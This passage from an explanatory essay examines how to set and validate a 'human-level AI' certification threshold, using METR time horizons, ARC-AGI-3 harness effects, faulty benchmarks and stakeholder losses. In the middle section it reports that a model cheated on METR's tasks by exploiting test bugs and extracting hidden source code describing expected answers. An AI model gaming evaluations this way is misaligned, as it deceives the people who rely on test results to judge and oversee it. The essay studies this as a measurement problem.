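
The minimum must also be low enough for ordinary people to meet, which rules out the median. If people's abilities in different domains have a correlation of 0.5, about three in ten people would reach the 25th percentile in every domain, and just under half would reach the 15th. A minimum at the 15th percentile is therefore stricter than it sounds, but it would still admit a system that was weak in every domain. The committee could exclude such systems by also requiring the ten percentiles to average at least 50. About two in five people would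 meet both requirements, so together they are a fairer description of "human level" than requiring the median in every domain. Averaging percentiles also limits how far one extraordinary score can make up for weaknesses, because no percentile exceeds 100.

### How often the system must succeed

A system that can do a task once may fail at the next attempt, so the threshold has to include a required success rate. The effect of the chosen rate is clearest in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced METR's "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

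METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR first estimates how long human experts take to complete each task, mostly by timing them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, which is usually much less than the human time.

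METR published its result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model would therefore have passed a threshold of "tasks that take an expert one hour" at 50% success and failed it at 80%.

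METR's curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert takes, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons imply a *k* of about 0.58. The model would then succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks, but would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes.

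The two-minute figure is an extrapolation and could be far off. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors explained in a note for METR (2026) that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so even the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. Probability gives the same number, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. For an 80% success rate, completing 14 tasks in a row would be equally strong evidence.

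Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar that doesn't show whether performance is reliable. This is a sound objection to using the 50% horizon as a pass mark. The METR author also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But people fail too, so a human-level threshold shouldn't require perfection. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes setting the required reliability at the human level instead of at a fixed percentage. This suits a human-level standard best, provided testers measure human failures carefully. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

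The drafters also have to specify what the percentage measures. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same 50% average, but an employer could rely on GPT-5 for the tasks it always completes and couldn't rely on the other model for any.

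A lenient rule for repeated attempts can make the pass mark almost meaningless. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) criticises a common scoring method that gives credit for a question if any one of 100 attempts is correct. Under this method, a system that was right only 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of getting credit. The report suggests stricter rules for practical use, such as allowing no errors, allowing errors only at the human rate, or requiring a majority of correct answers.

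Finally, a required success rate applies only to a particular set of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and tested several models again. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. If a contract had required a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have failed on the old suite and passed on the new one without any change to the model. METR had also changed its test software, but attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and random variation.

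METR revised its tasks again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). By then, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an account in The Information. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on real research work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.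 A model's success rate on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence of its success rate on other work, so a threshold needs to test both.

### Scores near the boundary

A system's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. A system that could answer 69% of all possible questions would usually score between 60% and 78% on a random set of 100. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error would shrink from about nine points either way to less than two, so a score of 69% would be good evidence that the system was above a pass mark of 67%. Repeating the same 100 questions many times would average out the system's inconsistency, but the score would still depend on which questions were chosen.

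Published results can be much less precise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to set a firm upper limit. A certifier could not have told from this result whether the model met a threshold of 8 hours, or even 40.

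The usual solution is to require the whole confidence interval to lie above the pass mark. If the interval includes the mark, the result is "no verdict". *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) suggests measuring the risk aversion of the people concerned and choosing the confidence level accordingly.

Retests also lower the effective confidence level. If a system must meet every condition with 97.5% confidence, a system that falls short on any of them has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A second attempt raises this limit to about 5%, and unlimited attempts would eventually let almost any system near the boundary pass.

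### A specimen clause

The following clause fixes all these choices. Its numbers are illustrative, and a committee could defend others.

1. This clause applies to one named version of an AI system, with the harness, tools and memory settings that the developer registers before the test.
2. The test covers the ten cognitive domains in annex A, with 60 unpublished tasks in each. At least half the tasks in each domain require human graders, who do not know whether a person or a system did the work.
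3. The reference class is adults aged 18 to 64 who live in the country named in annex B, have completed upper secondary education and are fluent in the language of the test.
4. The human baseline comes from a random sample of 1,000 such adults, whom the laboratory tests between 1 January and 30 June 2027. They receive $40 an hour and a bonus for each task they complete.
5. Participants and the system have the same instructions, time limits and tools, except that participants may not use AI. The system may use no more than $50 of computing per attempt.
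6. The system attempts each domain task five times, and its score is the percentage of all attempts that succeed. Participants attempt each task once. The laboratory converts the system's score in each domain into a percentile of the human sample.
7. The system also attempts 600 unpublished routine tasks once each. A task is routine if at least 95% of the participants who tried it succeeded.
8. The system meets the threshold if it reaches at least the 15th percentile in every domain, its ten percentiles average at least 50, and its success rate on routine tasks is at least 95%.
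9. The laboratory must establish each condition in paragraph 8 with 97.5% confidence, allowing for chance in the choice of tasks and participants. For the routine tasks, this means no more than 19 failures.
10. If the evidence shows with the same confidence that the system misses any condition, the result is "not met". In all other cases that do not meet paragraph 9, the result is "no verdict", and any contract or law that refers to this clause must state what follows from it.
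11. A developer may request one retest, on new tasks that the laboratory has given to the same human sample. The limit of two tests in 12 months covers all systems built on the same base model.
12. The result must cite edition 1 of this clause. It lapses after 24 months, or earlier if the developer changes anything registered under paragraph 1.

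## Whether the test measures what the definition says

A system could satisfy every paragraph of the specimen clause without being human-level if the tasks in the clause's annex measured something other than the abilities in the definition. Test specialists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

To defend a verdict of "human-level", a committee has to reason from what a system did in a test to what the system is. This reasoning, called a validity argument, has four links. The table applies them to ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

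| Link | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From observed play to a score | The score reflects how the system played, not faults in the games, the software or the scoring | Checks of the games, a fixed harness, a rule on cheating |
| From the score to unseen games | The system would do about as well on new games of the same kind | Games that represent a defined range and that developers have not trained on |
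| From unseen games to general ability | Doing well requires a general ability to learn, in machines as well as in people | Agreement with other tests of learning, and success outside games |
| From general ability to "human-level" | The ability meets the definition | An agreed definition, human results and a pass mark |

A committee that was 90% confident in each of the four links, assuming the earlier ones held, would be only about 66% confident in the verdict. Testing the system on more games would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't show whether skill at games amounts to general ability.

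### How often benchmark designers make the case

Designers of AI benchmarks often leave out part of this argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. They found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The main findings were:

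- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

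Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages are uncertain because one reviewer assessed most of the papers alone. When second reviewers assessed 46 of them, the average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Even so, a committee can't assume that a benchmark is valid just because a leading conference published it.

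### From observed play to a score

The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from counting a system's actions, which sounds objective, but the count depends heavily on the harness.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that ARC Prize has not published:

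| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than in its best result on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to none as with it set to low, an odd result that a certifier would want explained.

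OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this explanation.

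There is a good argument for each harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its customers use. The adapter makes a comparison with people fairer in one respect, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A certifier could use either harness, provided it named the harness on the certificate.

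Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against 30.16% in the official results. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is another example of how much one model's score can vary with the harness.

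The score also depends on how testers treat cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

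| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a contract had set the threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, the model's point estimate would have failed under the standard method and passed under the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

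The best way to treat cheating attempts depends on the purpose of the threshold. Someone caught cheating in an exam normally fails, and a buyer who needs honest work would want the same rule for a machine. But a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly, and finding the shortcut may have taken skill. If a law meant to trigger safeguards counted every cheating attempt as a failure, it could therefore underestimate a dangerous model's abilities. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A standard could set a maximum cheating rate and give "no verdict" above it. It would also have to specify the exact instructions, since METR believes their wording affects how often a model cheats.

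Some scores are wrong because the questions are faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, automated tests decide whether a model has fixed a fault in a program. The Decoder reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. With a pass mark of 90%, that programmer could fail while a model that had memorised the expected solutions passed.

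Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier is a score on the corrected set, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the original. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, which rules out impossible games and so gives that benchmark some protection against this kind of fault.

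### From the score to unseen tasks

A score describes how a system performed on the games it has played, but a verdict also has to cover games it hasn't played. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this distinction in its February 2026 statistical guide, *New Report*. The guide separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has greater uncertainty because it includes the chance involved in which questions the designers chose. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population.

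NIST illustrates the guide with 22 language models and three common benchmarks. It recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. This can reduce the uncertainty without more testing, but only if the model's extra assumptions are sound.

Statistics can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

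Training on the test material also weakens this link. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. When researchers wrote similar new problems, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that the models had learned some of the original problems or close variants. OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

A test can become less useful even if nobody leaks the answers. Developers keep the methods that raise a popular benchmark's scores, so over time their models become suited to that specific benchmark. The ARC-AGI series faces this pressure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI results for their models in 2025.

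ARC Prize reports its main ARC-AGI-3 results on hidden games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Developers may have had an advantage on the public games, or the hidden games may be harder. A committee could check by giving both sets to people who had never seen either. If people did equally well on both, the model's lower score on the hidden games would suggest that familiarity had helped it on the public ones.

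### From unseen tasks to general ability

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can explore, build a model of how a game works, set goals and make plans. High scores on new games are good evidence of these abilities within such games. But the games have fixed rules and a limited set of possible goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Psychologists have several ways to check whether a test reflects a broader ability. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if its results don't mainly reflect an unrelated ability, and predictive validity if they predict later performance. For ARC-AGI-3, a researcher could check whether systems that learn the games quickly also learn an unfamiliar office procedure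 quickly, and whether the scores mostly reflect skill at reading grids. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

OpenAI began investigating the harness with an informal check of convergent validity. GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on simple puzzle games, even though it had solved an open problem in mathematics and beaten a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This looked suspicious, and OpenAI traced much of the low score to the harness.

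Astra completed nearly all the puzzle games with the adapter but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The two tests may require different abilities, or what Astra does in the games may not carry over to other work. A committee would need to know which is true before treating the games as evidence of general ability.

Claims about what a test measures are often overstated. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics problems. They find its designers' broader claim that it measures logical reasoning less convincing, because a model also needs to understand the text and do the arithmetic. They recommend measuring such skills separately, then analysing whether a model's errors come from the ability under test or from something else.

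### Tests validated on people

Even a test with strong evidence of validity in people may measure something different in a machine. Psychologists call the property that would rule this out measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

*P*(correct | *θ*, *g*) = *P*(correct | *θ*)

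Here *θ* is the ability that the test is meant to measure and *g* is the group. The equation means that once the ability is known, the group makes no further difference. If a mathematics test uses difficult English, native speakers will do better than equally good mathematicians who are still learning English, because the test partly measures the learners' English.

The same memory test can measure different abilities in people and machines. A person who repeats a list of fifty words after hearing it once has an exceptional memory. A language model may be able to repeat the list only because the words are still in its input, and it may have no way to recall them the next day. A committee that used this test to measure memory would give both the same score.

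NIST provides some evidence that question difficulty differs between people and models. Question writers labelled each item in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, by difficulty, from undergraduate to expert level. These labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models, and the typical difficulty for models was nearly the same at each level. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Results from a human sample would help separate these explanations.

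A committee could check for invariance by comparing people and systems with the same total score, question by question. If 80% of the people solved a question and only 20% of the systems did, that question would probably be measuring something different in the two groups. As with the contrasting-groups method, it would be difficult to find enough independent systems. With only one system, a committee could still check whether the system's pattern of right and wrong answers would be unusual for a person with the same total.

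ARC-AGI-3 shows people its games on a screen but gives models each frame as text. The score also counts actions but not the thinking between them, so a model can reason through hundreds of possible moves before it acts without any penalty. A low action count may therefore reflect quick insight in a person but a long search in a model. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

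How much this matters depends on what the definition counts. If it counts tasks and the test consists of those tasks, the committee only has to know that the system does them. If it counts cognitive abilities, using the test means assuming that a correct answer indicates the same ability in a machine as in a person. A definition based on learning efficiency falls between these two, because the number of actions a system takes in a game is a fair measure of its efficiency only if it starts learning when the game starts.

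### From ability to "human-level"

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. That result supports human-level efficiency for one kind of skill but does not show that Astra can acquire every skill a human can, which is consistent with ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI.

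A score below 100% may also still be above the human average. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Astra scored 62.7% with the less favourable harness, so it may have beaten the average person even then, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Astra's comes from the hidden games.

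Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition, even when nobody disputes the test results. Aguilera Briones applied several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, cognitive profiles and learning efficiency, and was undecided under the economic definition. He did all the scoring himself. His evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems.

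### How tests age

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, according to its paper on the benchmark. On 3 September, Astra reached 62.7% with the Standard harness. Both scores come from the provider-neutral test, so the adapter can't explain the rise. ARC Prize also switched to an easier human baseline, which may have contributed a little because it helps systems that complete many levels.

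So the best score rose by 62 points in less than six months, while an international standard usually takes at least 18.

Rising scores alone aren't a reason to discard a pass-or-fail test. A brake test remains useful even if every bicycle on sale passes it, because buyers want to know that the brakes work. But a high score on an AI test can mean less as the test gets older. Early on, the problems are probably new to a system that does well. Later, developers may have trained their systems on similar games or chosen training methods because they raised the score. The ability needed to reach the same threshold could then decline.

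To tell real progress from preparation for the test, a committee would need new games that test the same abilities in a different form. The systems had probably improved generally if their scores held up on the new games, but a collapse would mean the old scores had reflected a narrower skill.

### Secret questions and public methods

The simplest protection against training on the test is to keep the questions secret. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which organisations submit unpublished datasets and NIST uses them to test models that developers submit. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but it started with three and had results from only one model.

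NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also worked with Scale AI on a secret set of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can examine the problems in SWE-bench Verified, whereas outsiders who suspect an error in a secret question cannot check it. A developer that failed a secret test might reasonably reject the result, and one that had helped write the questions would have an unfair advantage. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

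A committee can resolve much of this conflict by treating the method and the tasks separately. Part 4 of the bicycle standard describes the track and the test procedure, but it doesn't require every laboratory to use the same track. An AI standard could likewise publish the rules for writing tasks, the scoring software, the human results and a set of sample tasks, and keep the current tasks secret. Independent auditors could inspect the current tasks, and the laboratory could publish them after it stopped using them. Another laboratory would then repeat the test by writing new tasks to the same rules. A matching verdict would be stronger evidence than one from rerunning the original tasks, because it would also show that the result didn't depend on one set of tasks.

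New tasks need new human results, but collecting them may cost less than testing the AI. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game completed. At those rates, paying ten people to try each of 100 new games would cost about $13,000 to $18,000. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Designing good games would cost more, and a test of skilled work would need much better-paid participants.

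A refreshed set of tasks may be easier or harder than the old one, which the committee could detect by giving both sets to the same people. Version numbers identify which test a system took, but an unchanged system's score can still rise between versions, as GPT-5's did on METR's enlarged suite. Results also need a label for the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two conditions.

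NIST's 2026 guidance mainly helps with the first half of the validity argument. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. NIST's statistical guide covers how to infer performance on unseen questions from a score.

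Two later drafts have other purposes. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how organisations can design assessments around their own goals. That suits a hospital choosing a system better than a committee that wants one threshold for everyone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February, concerns uplift, which is how much a system improves what its users can do. A system could help people a great deal without matching them on its own.

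Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have also agreed on a guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). But the guide, which their network published as NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out evaluations of AI agents, although the network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them.

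The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluation for certification and to consider readers without technical training. This would be useful because a certificate turns a score into a claim that buyers and courts may rely on. A laboratory could follow all the current guidance on running a benchmark and still have no evidence that the benchmark measures general ability. A committee would have to commission research on that question itself, preferably before setting a pass mark.

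## Checking a threshold against the people it affects

A committee could have a valid test and still set a threshold that suits some people and harms others. An affected party is anyone who gains or loses when a certifier declares a threshold met or declines to. Most affected parties have no seat on a standards committee, so the committee needs another way to learn whether its threshold serves them.

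### Who gains or loses

The effect of a verdict depends on the contracts, laws and plans that refer to it. A wrong verdict could be a false declaration, where the system does not qualify, or a missed declaration, where it qualifies but nobody declares it. The table gives examples of the harm each could cause.

| Affected party | Cost of a false declaration | Cost of a missed declaration |
|---|---|---|
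| Workers | Employers cut jobs that the system cannot do | Retraining money tied to a declaration arrives late |
| Contracting firms | One side loses rights it should have kept | The other side waits for rights or payments it is due |
| Investors | They overpay for the developer's shares | They sell too early |
| Users | They rely on the system for work it does badly | They use a powerful system without the legal protections meant for it |
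| Regulators | They spend staff time on a system that does not need it | A dangerous system escapes safeguards |
| States that adopt definitions written elsewhere | They reorganise budgets around a claim they could not check | They start preparing too late |

Some parties also gain or lose from the verdict whether or not it is right. A correct declaration hurts a clerk whose employer is waiting for a certified system, and an early investor can profit from a false one by selling before anyone notices. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition based on economic work lets the same firm say that AGI is far off when it wants to avoid regulation and that AGI is arriving when it wants to raise money.

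A criterion that suits one group may be of little use to another. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, could apply their reported test of $100 billion in profits by looking at accounts, but a bookkeeper would learn nothing from it about her own job, because the profits could come from games or advertising.

The people who write thresholds are also rarely the ones most exposed to harm from a bad one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study covered AI risks in general, but if a committee set a threshold for triggering safeguards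 too high, other people would likewise bear most of the harm.

### Three meanings of validating a threshold

A committee that says it has validated a threshold with the people it affects could mean any of these:

- The parties accept the criterion. They understand it and are willing to live with verdicts based on it.
- The verdict tracks effects on them. When a certifier declares the threshold met, the changes that matter to them have happened or are about to.
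- The parties had a fair say. They could influence the criterion before the committee fixed it, even if they dislike the result.

A threshold can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Three economists might consult no one and still write a criterion that predicts job losses very well. An extensive public consultation might produce a criterion that most participants reject. Workers might accept a threshold because their union endorsed it, then find that verdicts based on it barely predict what happens to their jobs.

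People have long disputed whether the effects of a verdict should count in judging a test. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that anyone who evaluates a test must consider the social consequences of using it, both intended and unintended. In his view, a bad consequence counts against a test only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, either because the test leaves out part of the ability or because the scores partly reflect something else. Harm that follows from an accurate result is a problem of social policy.

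Suppose a certifier declares a system human-level and an insurance company dismisses its claims handlers as a result. If the test left out long-term memory and the system forgets every customer between calls, the faulty test caused both the dismissals and the bad service, and the committee should fix it. If the system handles claims as well as the staff did, the dismissals don't show that the test is faulty. A government might respond with redundancy pay or retraining, but changing the test would only hide what the system can do.

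Messick's distinction is harder to apply to the pass mark, because a test of human abilities that omits memory can be faulty, but there is no "true" pass mark for a committee to get wrong. Whoever sets the mark is therefore making social policy and cannot leave all of the consequences to a government.

The certificate's wording matters too. Messick lists "intelligence" among the labels that carry values the scores may not support. An employer would probably react very differently to a certificate stating that a system met edition 1 of a numbered clause than to one stating that it has human-level intelligence, even if both were based on identical scores. Messick recommends interpreting scores from several value perspectives and comparing a proposed use of a test with the alternatives. The insurance company, for example, might learn more from a month's trial on its own claims than from any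 certificate of AGI.

Some test theorists reject this broad idea of validity because it mixes what a score means with whether using it is wise. They think an accurate test stays accurate even when an employer misuses the result. In the Center for Assessment's *Face It*, a co-author of the validity chapter in a standard reference work on testing disagrees and calls consequences central to validity. For AGI, the disagreement mostly affects who studies the consequences. If they are part of validity, the committee has to study them before it publishes. Otherwise the job falls to the people who draft laws and contracts, who may know little about tests. It would be safer for the committee to do at least some of it.

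### Why each is hard to show

A researcher would want to question a random sample of the affected parties to find out whether they accept a criterion. Pollsters can sample voters from an electoral register, but nobody has a list of the people an AGI verdict would affect. Some of them will work for companies that have not yet thought of buying the system. Without a list, the researcher cannot say what share of the affected people accept the criterion.

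A committee can list groups instead of individuals. *Reality Check* (2025) describes a procedure from the UK's Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. This is a sensible start, but it covers only the groups that somebody thinks of, so a committee might list translators but miss the hospital patients who depend on them.

People with small stakes in a threshold rarely organise, which makes it hard to give them a fair say. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a large group wins something for all its members, each member benefits whether or not he helped, so most leave the effort to others. Suppose a lenient definition of AGI costs each of ten million users $5 a year and earns one developer $20 million. Together the users lose $50 million, more than the developer gains, but few users would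 spend a day reading a draft standard to save $5. The developer could pay a team to read it and still profit.

Standards work fits this pattern. ITU reports that staff of large technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on it, presumably in total across several people, and that this gives them disproportionate influence. Existing organisations, such as trade unions and consumer groups, can speak for some of the people who would never organise over a definition. But they too have to choose between working on AGI and working on the other things their members care about.

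Some people also have more at stake than others, but a simple count of opinions gives equal weight to someone who might lose a career and someone who might find a chatbot slightly more annoying. To account for this difference, a committee would need a common scale for very different losses. Saeri and colleagues used such a scale, with five levels of severity across ten areas of harm. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses and the collapse of democracy worldwide. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, since irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

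Finally, there is no outside measure of which threshold is right. An engineer can check a braking requirement against crash records, but there are no such records for where human-level AI begins. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison for this reason. A committee can specify the people, tasks and pass mark, as the specimen clause does, but these are its own choices.

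Researchers could still check a threshold against one particular effect. They might find, for instance, that companies replace far more bookkeepers with systems above the threshold than with systems below it. That would be good evidence for using the threshold in a labour law, but it would not show that the threshold belongs in a safety law.

### When two parties want opposite verdicts

Affected parties can agree completely about the evidence and still want different decisions. A certifier is never sure that a system qualifies, and wrongly certifying it would harm some parties more, while wrongly rejecting it would harm others more.

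Let *p* be the probability that the system qualifies, *F* a party's loss from a false declaration and *M* its loss from a missed one. Assume for now that a correct verdict costs the party nothing. If the certifier declares the threshold met, the party's expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the certifier does not, it is *pM*. The party should want a declaration when the first amount is smaller than the second:

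(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Rearranging gives

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

False and missed declarations affect a safety regulator and a union of office workers differently. A false declaration leads the regulator to carry out some unnecessary inspections, while a missed one leaves a dangerous system without safeguards. For the union, a false declaration means that employers replace its members with a system that cannot do their jobs, while a missed one only delays a retraining fund. The numbers below are invented.

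| | Regulator | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a false declaration, *F* | 1 | 9 |
| Loss from a missed declaration, *M* | 4 | 1 |
| Wants a declaration when *p* is above | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Expected loss at *p* = 0.60, if declared | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Expected loss at *p* = 0.60, if not declared | 2.4 | 0.6 |

At a probability of 0.60, the regulator wants a declaration and the union does not. They would disagree at every probability between 0.20 and 0.90, so more testing would end their disagreement only if it moved the probability out of that range.

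One way to decide is to add up the parties' expected losses. At 0.60, the total is 4.0 if the certifier makes the declaration and 3.0 if it doesn't, so it should not make the declaration. But if there were three parties like the regulator for every one like the union, the combined threshold would fall from about 0.67 to 0.48, and the certifier should make it. The result depends on which kinds of party are on the list and how many there are of each. Adding the losses also assumes that one unit of loss means the same to a regulator as to an office worker.

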